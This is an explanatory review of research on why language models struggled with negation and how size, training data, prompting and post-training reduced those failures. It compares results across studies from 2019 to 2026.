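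An earlier paper by the same group, *Limits for Learning with Language Models* (Asher, Bhar and colleagues, 2023), concerns the word "every". The group considers a model that reads a list such as "object 1 is blue, object 2 is blue" and must decide whether it fits "every object is blue". The list can be any length, including infinite. They accept that a network can represent the right rule to any precision, but argue that training on finite examples can't find it.

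Asher and colleagues classify concepts using the Borel hierarchy, which ranks sets by how many steps it takes to build them from simple ones. The lowest level contains facts that can be settled by checking finitely many objects on the list, such as "object 5 is blue". "Every object is blue" is one level higher, because a single red object refutes it but no finite number of blue objects confirms it. They prove that, under their assumptions, models can learn some concepts at the lowest level and none above it. This theorem doesn't explain why BERT failed on robins, although they present it as complementing the evidence on negation. "Object 5 is not blue" is also at the lowest level, since checking object 5 settles it.

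Asher and colleagues' proof works under either of two assumptions. One is that the probability of a string falls as it gets longer. Because they count a concept as learned only if the probability of every matching string stays above a fixed threshold, a long enough string will fail that test even if the model applies the rule perfectly. The other is that the model starts by treating all hypotheses as equally likely. After 100 blue objects, "every object is blue" is then no more likely than "the first 100 are blue and the next is red". A child who started with the same assumption could never learn "every" either. Real networks favour some patterns over others before training, and Asher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their results hold under different assumptions.

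The experiments show real failures, but the theorem doesn't explain them, because failing on a list of two objects has nothing to do with infinity. After "The car is blue. The house is red," BERT-large's output was that everything was blue. RoBERTa-large identified the odd object in some lists of two to four, but never in lists of five to ten. In January 2023, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a beret was blue and was a hat, but counted only one blue hat when there were two.

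### How often do people write "not"?

The main rival explanation is that models see too few useful negations. Kassner and Schütze suspected this in 2019, and Truong, Baldwin and colleagues suggested it as a possible reason in *Language models are not naysayers* (2023). In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* (2020), Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues used an automatic detector to count the sentences containing a negation in SNLI, RTE and MNLI, which developers use to train and test models on whether one sentence follows from another.

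| Text | Sentences with a negation |
|---|---|
| Written conversations | 29.9% |
| Books | 28.5% |
| Spoken conversations | 27.4% |
| Wikipedia | 8.7% |
| MNLI | 22.6% |
| RTE | 7.2% |
| SNLI | 1.2% |

Negation is common in English, but it is much rarer in Wikipedia, which supplied about three-quarters of BERT's training text, and in SNLI, whose sentences come from picture captions, which usually describe what a picture contains. People also rarely negate plain facts. As Kassner told Quanta Magazine, people who give their date of birth don't go on to list the dates on which they were not born. A model's training text may therefore contain "not" millions of times but almost never a negated plain fact, which is what the 2019 tests required.

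A model can often ignore the negations in a dataset and still answer correctly. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues sampled 100 pairs with negation from each dataset and found that removing the negation left the correct answer unchanged in 76 percent of the RTE pairs, 48 percent of the SNLI pairs and 52 percent of the MNLI pairs. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, found a similar pattern in eight other datasets. In QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a passage answers a question, 97.7 percent of negations did not affect the correct answer. A RoBERTa model trained on QNLI scored 0.92 out of 1 when the negation did not affect the answer and 0.67 when it did.

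On the strictest architectural claim, the design can't represent negation and no change of data will help, but if the data is at fault, the same network should improve when it trains on text in which "not" affects the answer. Adding more of the usual text may not be enough. That fits a result from Truong and colleagues, who tested GPT-Neo models of different sizes on negated facts and found that the smallest made the fewest errors.

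The early evidence didn't fully support the data explanation either. Balanced data had not been enough for BERT in Kassner and Schütze's artificial language. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues wrote new sentence pairs in which negation mattered, and found that fine-tuning on them did not solve the problem for MNLI, the hardest of the three datasets. They suggested that transformers might be unable to learn the intricacies of negation in MNLI. But they had created only 1,500 new pairs from it, which is little training data for a dataset of long sentences from ten genres. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco also found that the share of unimportant negations in a dataset did not reliably predict how badly a model did on the important ones. They concluded that progress might require both new data and more powerful models.

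Later evidence favours the data explanation more clearly. Yoon and colleagues improved Gemma's performance by training it on negated questions, as that explanation predicts. The result also fits Ettinger's view that the original objective gives too little incentive, because their method changed the size of the corrections as well as the data. It does not fit the claim that the design can't represent the negation of a simple fact.

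### A forecast from May 2023

Quanta Magazine brought many of these explanations together in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The article said that language models still struggled with negation and that this was "unlikely to change anytime soon", and it gave examples from current chatbots. When asked which animals have wings but don't have paws or lay eggs, Google's Bard answered that there were none. ChatGPT named bats but added flying squirrels and flying lemurs, which have no wings. Kassner told ChatGPT that Alice was not born in Germany and asked whether she was born in Hamburg, and it replied that it didn't know.

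The researchers in the article disagreed about the cause. Ettinger blamed the training objective and suspected that models would need to move away from predicting words. She said that failures on negation had stayed fairly consistent as models grew, but went no further than saying that nobody could guarantee that more data and computing power would solve the problem. Kassner blamed the shortage of negative sentences, doubted that more data would necessarily help and expected progress to slow, although she admitted that she had never imagined the gains of the previous few years. Lukasiewicz said that the way language models learn doesn't naturally solve the problem, but hoped that training on images and sound would help. Pascale Fung, an AI researcher in Hong Kong, pointed out that there are infinitely many things that something is not. However, a model doesn't need to list them to avoid the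 one answer that a question rules out.

The article itself made a stronger claim than most of the people it quoted. It said that models learn meaning from which words appear together and that it is "impossible to learn what 'not' is this way". It also attributed the failure partly to stop words, common words such as "the" and "with" that some programs delete before analysing a text. "Not" is on many lists of stop words, so deleting them can reverse the meaning of a sentence. But the article acknowledged that this happens in older, specialised systems. BERT and ChatGPT receive every word, so the deletion of stop words can't have caused their failures.

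The quoted researchers mostly blamed the training data and objective, both of which developers can change. None argued that attention or a fixed number of layers made it impossible for models to handle negation. The article also reported that two of them, Jang and Lukasiewicz, had found ChatGPT better at negation than earlier models, which Jang attributed to training on human feedback. If he was right, post-training had already begun to reduce a problem that the article presented as lasting.

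## What made the failures shrink from 2022 to 2024?

Jang credited human feedback with ChatGPT's better grasp of "not". But between 2022 and 2024 developers also built larger models, used more training text and tuned the models to follow instructions, while users learned to ask for step-by-step reasoning. A newer model often had all of these advantages over an older one, so we can't tell from its higher score which of them helped. Experiments that changed one thing at a time are more informative, and some early ones suggested that increasing a model's size made it worse at handling "not".

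### Why did larger models do worse at first?

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling. One of the eleven winning tasks consisted of negated questions. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) describes the full collection, NeQA, which has 1,718 questions with two choices each. One question is "Bill Gates does not work for?", with the choices "Microsoft" and "IBM". About 70 percent of the questions come from Kassner and Schütze's negated facts.

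For their main tests, Zhang and colleagues picked 100 questions from topics on which larger models did clearly better without negation. With a plain prompt, the smallest GPT-3 (350 million weights) got 54 percent of the negated questions right, about as good as guessing, while the largest (175 billion) got only 33 percent. Without the negation, the smallest got 44 percent right and the largest 76 percent. The largest model mostly answered as if "not" were absent, so its higher accuracy on the original questions led to more wrong answers on the negated ones.

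More helpful prompts changed this. One prompt added a hint that if a question contains a negation, the model should choose the wrong answer to the original question. Another gave three worked solutions, each of which answered the question without "not" and then took the other choice. The largest GPT-3 rose to 51 percent with the hint and 65 percent with the worked solutions. With the worked solutions, larger versions of GPT-3 did better than smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues saw the same progression across four families of models. As prompts and models got stronger, performance went from falling with model size, to U-shaped (falling and then rising), to rising. But the worked solutions also made the task easier, because they supplied a procedure that works whenever there are exactly two choices.

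Solved examples without reasoning often lowered scores. The score of text-davinci-001, an OpenAI model trained on human demonstrations, fell from 31 to 9 percent. The questions had two choices, so reversing every answer would have given it 91 percent, which means the model clearly had the information it needed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn the format of an answer from such examples, but not the rule that connects the answer to the question.

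### Knowing the answer and noticing "not"

Zhang and colleagues explain the U shape by splitting the task into two skills. Let $q$ be a model's accuracy on the plain question, and let $d$ be the chance that it treats the negated question differently. If it does, it reverses its plain answer, and it is right whenever the plain answer would have been right. Otherwise it repeats its plain answer, and it is right only when that answer would have been wrong:

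$$\text{accuracy on negated questions}=dq+(1-d)(1-q)$$

If a model never registers the negation ($d=0$), raising $q$ from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers its accuracy on negated questions from 0.4 to 0.1. If $d$ then rises to 0.9 while $q$ stays at 0.9, accuracy rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The formula can also be written as $(1-d)+(2d-1)q$, so a higher $q$ lowers accuracy when $d$ is below 0.5 and raises it when $d$ is above 0.5.

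To measure $d$, Zhang and colleagues showed models pairs such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love" and asked whether the two sentences were the same or different. A score of 50 percent, the level expected from guessing, counts as $d=0$, and a perfect score counts as $d=1$. Two trends combine to produce a U-shaped curve. As models got larger, their knowledge grew fairly steadily, while their ability to tell the sentences apart stayed near the level of guessing and then jumped.

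The formula is meant to explain trends rather than predict exact scores. The table compares the formula's predictions with the results for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Plain questions | Telling the sentences apart | Negated questions: formula | Negated questions: actual | Actual, with hint | Actual, with worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (largest) | 76% | 53% | 27% | 33% | 51% | 65% |
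| text-davinci-001 | 88% | 51% | 14% | 31% | 49% | 89% |
| text-davinci-002 | 94% | 95% | 85% | 56% | 88% | 98% |
| text-davinci-003 | 95% | 99% | 93% | 71% | 86% | 98% |

The formula predicts the right direction but greatly overestimates the performance of the two newest models. Text-davinci-002 answered 94 percent of the plain questions correctly and almost always distinguished negated sentences from plain ones, yet it got only 56 percent of the negated questions right. Detecting the negation was not enough, because the model also had to use it when choosing an answer. Adding a hint about how to do this raised its score to 88 percent, which is strong evidence that the 56 percent reflected the model's default behavior and not a limit on what its network could compute.

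Training data can affect when a model starts to respond to "not", according to a separate experiment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on film reviews. They ended most reviews with a sentence such as "This does suggest it is good" and a few with a negated version. When 0.01 percent of the reviews had a negated ending, larger models did worse on negated test sentences. At 0.1 percent, performance fell and then rose with model size, and at 1 percent, larger models did better. Training on the same data three times instead of once also shifted the trend towards larger models doing better.

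Their explanation is that training reduces the average error, so a model learns the common sentences first and the rare ones later. This fits the calculation that a negated sentence provides only a small training signal. The experiment was small and artificial, but the models' design and next-word objective stayed the same, and only the data and the amount of training determined whether larger models did worse or better. In this experiment, at least, inverse scaling was a stage of training and not a limit of the models' design.

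### Did the turn need human feedback?

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM on all eleven winning tasks. The largest PaLM had 540 billion weights and took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the competition. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six, including the negated questions, showed U-shaped scaling, and performance on the remaining task improved with size throughout.

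Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a "distractor", an easier task that pulls models towards the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models learn to ignore it. For a negated question, the natural distractor is the same question without "not", so this explanation is close to Zhang and colleagues'. Wei and colleagues didn't test their explanation directly.

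This PaLM was a base model, so neither instruction tuning nor human feedback can explain the upturn. The upturn was also modest, and even the best PaLM scored close to chance on the negated questions. Adding one worked solution to the prompt made accuracy on those questions rise steadily with model size. It also brought every size of PaLM close to 100 percent on modus tollens, the inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P".

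Written reasoning didn't fix every problem models had with negation. *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) tested dozens of models on syllogisms, some about fictional things, and found that replacing a word such as "plausible" with "implausible" still caused trouble when the models reasoned step by step.

### What did instruction tuning add?

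The first results on instruction tuning were discouraging. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, reversed the instructions for nine existing datasets, so that they asked for an incorrect answer or an unnatural story ending instead of a correct or natural one. Larger models did better on the original instructions and worse on the reversed ones. Their average over both stayed near 50 percent, which is what a model would score if it treated the two instructions as identical. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, was only slightly better. Three 13-year-olds who answered a sample of the questions beat the best method by about 31 percentage points on average.

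Jang, Ye and Seo also fine-tuned small models on reversed instructions. The models improved on those but did correspondingly worse on the original ones. The training data offers a simpler explanation for this than a deep limit. Every training example asked for a wrong answer, so a model could do well by always giving one, without using the instruction.

They conjectured that the bias came from pre-training text, in which the reversed instructions are rare. They thought the problem would be hard to solve without balancing positive and negative text, which they called practically infeasible. The GPT-2 experiment gives some reason to doubt that balance is necessary, since 1 percent negated sentences was enough there.

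Truong and colleagues got more encouraging results in 2023 when they compared a GPT-3 model with a later InstructGPT model on a range of negation tests. They reported that GPT-3 did no better on most tests than a model with 125 million weights, less than a thousandth of its size. The table shows the classification tests. "With reminder" means that the prompt also pointed out the negation, for example by stating that the question required reasoning about it.

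| Test | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with reminder | FLAN-T5 with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or antonym? | 50.1% | 68.7% | 78.0% | 50.7% |
| SNLI with added negation | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| MNLI with added negation | 35.9% | 54.8% | 62.5% | 35.4% |
| RTE with added negation | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% | 77.0% |
| NaN-NLI (negation of part of a sentence) | 46.9% | 64.7% | 68.2% | 37.6% |
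| MoNLI (negation and categories) | 54.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

InstructGPT did better on every test except MoNLI. The reminder usually improved its results further, which it didn't do for the other models. But Truong and colleagues point out that nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in InstructGPT's training data. If it included similar tasks, the model may have learned those tasks rather than negation in general.

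FLAN-T5 is an open model with 11 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, that Google fine-tuned on a large mixture of tasks with instructions. It was well ahead of GPT-3 on the SNLI and RTE inference tests, slightly behind on MNLI and further behind on the other two, and it had the benefit of the reminder. Truong and colleagues say that it beat GPT-3 on most of these tests and conclude that instruction tuning matters much more than size, but their figures support this less clearly.

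One type of error on MoNLI survived. Owning a dog implies owning a mammal, but not owning a dog doesn't imply not owning a mammal, since someone without a dog might have a cat. Truong and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT had learned the first rule and applied it to negated sentences too. ChatGPT made the same mistake in an example from February 2023, and its explanation showed the same faulty reasoning. But models can learn to avoid this error. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the negated part of MoNLI, or on another negation test, leads to near-perfect scores.

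On the synonym test, models with up to 175 billion weights scored at chance, while BERT-large, with about 340 million, had scored 92.5 percent in earlier work after fine-tuning on the task. Telling opposites apart therefore required training that rewarded the distinction, not a bigger network or a new design.

Instruction tuning did not help when models had to complete a sentence such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___". Truong and colleagues measured the share of probability among a model's top predictions that went to known wrong answers. It was 17.2 percent for GPT-3, 19.5 percent for InstructGPT and 8.3 percent for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The measure is imperfect because a model can also score low by writing something irrelevant. But it does show that the gains depended on the kind of question, since InstructGPT had improved at judging negated sentences but not at completing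 them.

### Was it human feedback?

Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, provided the evidence for the claim about human feedback. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 pairs of questions in which a negation should reverse the answer, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. They compared these rates with results from their earlier study, with a colleague, of two older models, T5-large and Electra-large, fine-tuned on each task. In the table, lower is better. The task in MRPC is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in RTE and SNLI it is to judge whether one follows from the other.

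| Model | MRPC | RTE | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.0% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4 | 33.5% | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.8% |
| Electra-large, fine-tuned | 77.0% | 17.3% | 5.4% |

ChatGPT was better than both older models on RTE, much better than Electra on MRPC, and worse than both on SNLI. Its errors often had nothing to do with negation. If a model wrongly labels two sentences as different in meaning, the same label is correct after "not" is added. Jang and Lukasiewicz therefore also counted only the cases where ChatGPT's original answer was correct. In those cases, its answer stayed the same after negation only 7.0 percent of the time on MRPC, 2.1 percent on RTE and 1.3 percent on SNLI.

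That is a good result for a model with no special training on these tasks. Jang and Lukasiewicz believe it comes from human feedback, but they had no version of ChatGPT without feedback to compare, and they leave the effect of feedback to future research. Without human feedback, T5-large matched ChatGPT on MRPC and beat it on SNLI, so feedback can't be the only way to get such results.

Using another test, Nguyen and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion about feedback. Their dataset, xNot360, has 360 pairs of sentences, and the model has to say whether the second sentence negates the first. It does in half of the pairs, so GPT-2, which answered "yes" every time, scored 50 percent. The model they call GPT-3 scored 60.6 percent, GPT-3.5 fell to 43.1 percent, and GPT-4 reached 78.3 percent. Nguyen and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as the first of these models to use RLHF and suggest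 that catering to users' preferences may have hurt its logic.

However, the GPT-3 model in that comparison was text-davinci-003, which Zhang and colleagues list as trained with reinforcement learning. So the drop from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 does not show the effect of adding RLHF. GPT-4, which also had RLHF, did best.

The test also partly measures whether a model knows what "negation" means in formal logic. All four models wrongly said that "If you do not drive in the designated lane, you will avoid penalties" negates "If you drive in the designated lane, you will avoid penalties." Both would be true if nobody ever got a penalty, so neither negates the other. In classical logic, the negation of "if A, then B" is "A, and not B". Many people would make the same mistake, and a model could make it while using "not" correctly in ordinary questions.

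### A new shortcut in place of the old one

García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, came closer to isolating the effect of post-training, because they tested open models before and after instruction tuning. They used a dictionary-like database to generate 381,300 sentences, about two-thirds of them negated, and asked models whether each was true or false. The sentences came in sets such as "Bills are commonly part of birds" and "Bills are never part of birds", with matching sentences about human bodies. The table shows accuracy on each type. Each pair lists the base model first, then a version of it further trained on instructions or conversations.

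| Model | "part of birds" (true) | "never part of birds" (false) | "part of human bodies" (false) | "never part of human bodies" (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11–12B | 96.6% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 99.8% |
| FLAN-T5 | 86.1% | 96.1% | 94.6% | 6.2% |
| LLaMA 13B | 85.8% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 90.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 83.1% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 2.6% |
| Falcon 40B | 90.9% | 13.9% | 11.6% | 83.3% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 64.3% | 76.8% | 71.4% | 16.6% |

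The base models answered "true" to nearly everything. After further training, FLAN-T5 and Vicuna could tell most true sentences from false ones when there was no negation. But they answered "false" to nearly every negated sentence, so they scored high on the false ones and very low on the true ones. A test containing only false negated sentences would have shown T5's accuracy on negation rising from 3 to 96 percent, even though the model had only changed its default answer from "true" to "false".

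García-Ferrero and colleagues then fine-tuned Vicuna on about 268,500 of their sentences, and its accuracy on new facts rose from 57.8 to 95.7 percent. To find out what it had learned, they repeated the training with parts of the data left out. Trained only on positive sentences, Vicuna got about 6 percent of the negated ones right. Trained only on negated sentences, it got about 96 percent of those right but only 4.5 percent of the positive ones. It did well on both kinds when the training data included both. Jang, Ye and Seo trained their models only on reversed instructions, which may have had the same effect as training Vicuna only on negated sentences.

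How well Vicuna handled new ways of expressing negation depended on which ones it had seen in training. When it was trained on positive sentences plus negations outside the verb, such as "in no context", it reached 94.9 percent accuracy on negated verbs, such as "is not". Swapping the two kinds of negation gave only 79.5 percent. García-Ferrero and colleagues also trained Vicuna on one relation at a time, such as "is a synonym of" or "is part of", and found that what it learned did not carry over to all the other relations. They conclude that the models relied on patterns in the data and did not learn a general concept of negation.

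Their results give little support for their suggestion that handling negation properly "may also require novel neural architectures". The failures to generalise came after training on narrow slices of data, and the same network did well when the data covered more cases. The experiments also required an immediate "true" or "false", so they didn't test whether the models would do better if they could reason first.

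### Which change mattered most?

We can roughly separate the causes by comparing OpenAI's models, because Zhang and colleagues list how OpenAI trained each one. Text-davinci-001 was trained on human demonstrations. On negated questions with a plain prompt, it scored 31 percent, no better than the original GPT-3's 33 percent. With worked solutions, it scored 89 percent and GPT-3 scored 65 percent. So the demonstrations seem to have taught it to follow a procedure, but not to use that procedure unprompted.

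The biggest jump came with text-davinci-002. The ability to tell a sentence from its negation rose from 51 to 95 percent, and accuracy with a plain prompt rose from 31 to 56 percent. This model had also learned from demonstrations, but OpenAI built it on a newer model, code-davinci-002. The improvement therefore came before any reinforcement learning, and the newer underlying model is a likely cause.

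Text-davinci-003 added reinforcement learning with reward models. Accuracy with a plain prompt rose again, from 56 to 71 percent, but accuracy with the hint stayed about the same (88 and 86 percent). If this pattern is real, reinforcement learning mainly made the model do by default what it could already do when told how. But each figure comes from only 100 questions, and OpenAI did not publish the details of its training, so other things may have changed between versions. Truong and colleagues used text-davinci-001 as their GPT-3 and text-davinci-003 as their InstructGPT, so their comparison spans both steps and can't isolate the effect of feedback.

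*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* gives clearer evidence that better data can help without the other changes. Rezaei and Blanco gave BERT and RoBERTa extra training on pairs of sentences from Wikipedia. The models had to decide whether the second sentence was the one that followed the first or a version of it with negation added or removed. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" could be followed by "It didn't display any images" but not by "It displayed some images". The smaller RoBERTa's consistency on CondaQA, the test with four versions of each passage, rose from 2.4 to 17.6 percent without a larger network or human feedback. The later method that Yoon and colleagues used on Gemma also changed the training but not the design.

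Size, data, prompts and post-training all contributed in at least some experiments. Size helped only once models had begun to register "not", and the right data could make this happen earlier. Prompts and instruction tuning then helped models use that information. The evidence for human feedback is the weakest because it comes from comparing models that differed in several ways. A better test would give the same negation questions to the base, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions of one open model. García-Ferrero and colleagues compared the first two versions, but none of these studies compared all three.

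None of the gains in models whose design is public required a new architecture. GPT-2, PaLM, T5 and RoBERTa all improved on at least some negation tests with greater size, different training or better prompts. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's design, so an architectural change could have contributed to its results.

The failures had shrunk by then but not disappeared. The 2025 survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* cites an experiment in which Llama 2-70B, an open model from Meta, answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?"

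## How well do models of 2025 and 2026 handle negation?

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 seem to give opposite answers. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 480 logic problems that each specified what "not" meant, and it solved them all. Yoon and colleagues asked the same model questions such as "What is not the capital of India?" When it had answered the plain version correctly, it gave a different answer to the negated version only 60 percent of the time.

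### Four meanings of "not"

Bao and colleagues built their test, NAF-Bench, from logic programs, which are lists of if-then rules. In these programs, "not c" means roughly that nothing establishes c, much as a court treats a defendant as innocent if nobody proves guilt. Logicians have made this idea precise in several ways. The versions agree on simple programs but can disagree when the rules form a loop, as in this example from the paper:

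- a is true if b is true.
- b is true if c is not true.
- c is true if d is not true.
- d is true if b is not true.

If b is true, then c is not true, because b's only rule requires this. But c lacks support only if d is true, and d is true only if b is not, which contradicts the assumption. If b is not true, then d is true, so c has no support and b is true, which is also a contradiction. No consistent solution exists, and whether a is true depends on which meaning of "not" the prompt specifies. The table gives the answer under each meaning, followed by the models' accuracy on all the test problems that used that meaning.

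| Meaning of "not" | When is a statement true? | Is a true here? | Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | o4-mini | Three open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | It holds in at least one consistent solution | No, since there are no solutions | 100% | 100% | 62–72% |
| Skeptical | It holds in every consistent solution | Yes, since no solution is an exception | 100% | 98% | 61–67% |
| Well-founded | The facts establish it; unresolved loops are "undefined" | Undefined | 100% | 81% | 31–74% |
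| Prolog-style (SLDNF) | A step-by-step search proves it | No answer, since the search never ends | 100% | 100% | 31–59% |

The skeptical answer is "yes" only because no solution exists, just as every pupil in an empty classroom passed the exam. A model can therefore get the right answer for the wrong reason. On 30 problems with this type of loop, Meta's open model Llama3-8B answered 25 correctly under the skeptical meaning but only 2 under the credulous one. It seems to have followed the rules forward to "yes" without accounting for the contradiction. None of its explanations for the 25 correct answers mentioned that no solution existed. The explanations from Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it every time under both meanings.

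The weaker models often read the rules correctly but failed to apply them. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to identify a loop as undefined and then treat it as false in the next step. On a separate set of well-founded problems, the open model Qwen2.5-coder scored 59 percent. Its score rose to 82 percent when the prompt told it to write down the value of every statement before answering, and to 95 percent when it only had to translate the rules into code for a solver. DeepSeek-R1 scored low partly because of the answer format. It concluded "undefined" in 80 percent of the relevant problems but chose the matching answer letter in only 26 percent.

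The gap between the open and closed models in the table does not extend to all open models. The three open models in the table are fairly old and have between 8 and 32 billion weights. Google's newer Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights, scored between 78 and 100 percent on the four meanings in another version of the benchmark. On that version, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-coder, which are about the same size, scored between 58 and 86 percent.

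When the prompt didn't specify a meaning, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers to all 120 programs. They answered "yes" if *a* was true in every consistent solution and at least one solution existed, and otherwise said they couldn't tell. This policy is sensible but matches none of the four meanings, so a user who needs a particular one has to name it. Bao and colleagues point out that their problems are artificial and that they tested the top models on programs of only one size. A perfect score on these programs doesn't guarantee success on longer or more complicated rules.

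### How often did models repeat their answers?

Yoon and colleagues made 105,048 pairs of plain and negated questions from six existing datasets. They negated each question in up to four ways, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The table shows the answer change rate for each dataset.

| Source of questions | Gemma 3-4B | Gemma 3-12B | Gemma 3-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
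| Facts, as questions (PopQA) | 40.8% | 58.1% | 68.2% | 55.3% | 66.3% |
| Facts, as sentences to complete (RippleEdits) | 14.1% | 31.1% | 44.8% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| Invented families (PhantomWiki) | 66.4% | 50.4% | 70.1% | 39.1% | 67.0% |
| Invented names (SynthWorlds) | 35.0% | 42.3% | 42.9% | 31.6% | 34.9% |
| Images (GQA) | 46.3% | 58.3% | 77.5% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| Images of objects and their parts (PTR) | 31.8% | 44.4% | 72.5% | 57.1% | 68.6% |
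| Average | 39.1% | 47.4% | 62.6% | 48.0% | 60.3% |

When Sonnet 5 did change its answer, the new answer was the right kind of thing, such as another city, about 95 percent of the time. So it failed mainly by keeping its original answer.

These figures can't be compared with the accuracy scores from 2022. On the two-choice NeQA questions, a model that ignored "not" did worse the more answers it knew to the questions without "not". Yoon and colleagues removed that effect by leaving out questions the model couldn't answer. A rate of 60 percent is poor, because a model that named cities at random would change its answer almost every time, while one that ignored "not" would score zero.

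Within the Gemma 3 family, the average rose with size, and it rose at every step on five of the six datasets, so there is no inverse scaling here. But general ability can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3-27B did slightly better than Sonnet 5 even though Sonnet 5 got more of the plain questions right (54 percent against 45).

In this study, GPT-5.6 Luna filtered the questions, judged the answers and was also one of the models tested. This could have introduced bias, but that's unlikely to explain the main result. Yoon and colleagues had three people check a sample of Gemma 3-12B's answers. In 100 of 102 cases, the majority agreed with Luna about whether the model had repeated itself.

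### Why can one model do both?

An obvious difference is written reasoning. In the sample outputs that Bao and colleagues print, Sonnet 5 works out the loop and then each statement that depends on it before giving its answer. In describing their evaluation, Yoon and colleagues don't specify whether the closed models could reason before answering, and Bao and colleagues don't state how much reasoning effort they allowed. Reasoning may well account for much of the gap, but that can't be established from these two papers.

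The questions are also very different. NAF-Bench defines "not", and each problem has one correct answer. "What is by no means the capital of India?" has countless correct answers, and it's hard to see why anyone would ask it. Someone who wanted another city would say "Name an Indian city other than New Delhi." Someone who typed "What is not the capital of India?" might have included "not" by mistake, in which case "New Delhi" would be the helpful reply. In 2022, Gubelmann and Handschuh raised a similar objection to the robin sentences.

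Yoon and colleagues' filter didn't address this, because its instructions were to judge grammar and meaning and ignore whether a question sounded natural. It removed 17 percent of the questions. Some failed because the negation changed the meaning in the wrong way, and most of these used "never", which can suggest a claim about time ("What is never the capital of India?"). Yoon and colleagues also had people check a sample of the questions, but that check doesn't show how people would answer them.

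However, two other findings are harder to explain as models politely correcting a slip. Averaged over the six open models, models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Models also tended to have a favourite answer to negated questions of a given type, and they repeated the original answer more often when it was that favourite. This suggests that some models register the negation and then fall back on a favourite that is wrong. But the evidence is partly circular, because Yoon and colleagues identified the favourites from the same outputs, and an answer could become a favourite simply because the model kept repeating it. Their analysis of the models' internals gives better evidence.

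The failure does not require memorised facts, even though "New Delhi" is strongly associated with "capital of India" and NAF-Bench's letters have no associations. Sonnet 5 had its lowest rate, 35 percent, on questions about invented names, where it had to find the answer in the text supplied. However, this was by far the smallest of the six datasets, and some of its questions are very awkward ("Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?").

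A direct test would give Sonnet 5 the same questions with and without reasoning, and with and without a note that "not" is intentional. The note might help a lot, as Zhang and colleagues' hint did with text-davinci-002. Sonnet 5's perfect score on NAF-Bench shows that it can use negation, but is consistent with the claim that it often doesn't do so by default when answering odd questions.

### "Not correct" and "incorrect"

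*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026) shows how much the wording of a negation can matter. Hasan, Greff and Grissom tested 29 models on short inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". For example, they gave the premise "Savir must be at the party" and asked "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" or the same question with "not correct" in place of "incorrect". They counted "no" as the right answer to both. The table shows four models' accuracy on questions with a negative prefix ("incorrect" or "invalid") and on matching questions with "not".

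| Model | Negative prefix | "Not" | "Yes" answers with prefix | "Yes" answers with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 18.1% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |

A model that guessed would score about 50 percent, so confusion can't explain a score as low as Sonnet 4.6's 17.5 percent. In everyday English, "Is it not correct that she'll be there?" often means "She'll be there, won't she?", and then the right answer is "yes". Scored by that reading, Sonnet 4.6 was right about 82 percent of the time. Hasan and colleagues themselves call this wording ambiguous. But a model that ignored "not" would give the same answers as one that understood the question as a request for agreement, so the test can't distinguish between the two.

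Ambiguity may not fully explain the low accuracy on "Does it not follow that...?" questions, which averaged 29.2 percent across all models. "Is it not probable that Savir will be at the party?" can also sound like a request for agreement, but average accuracy on questions of this form was 56.5 percent, about the same as for questions with "incorrect". So the effect depends on the whole phrase and not just on the word "not".

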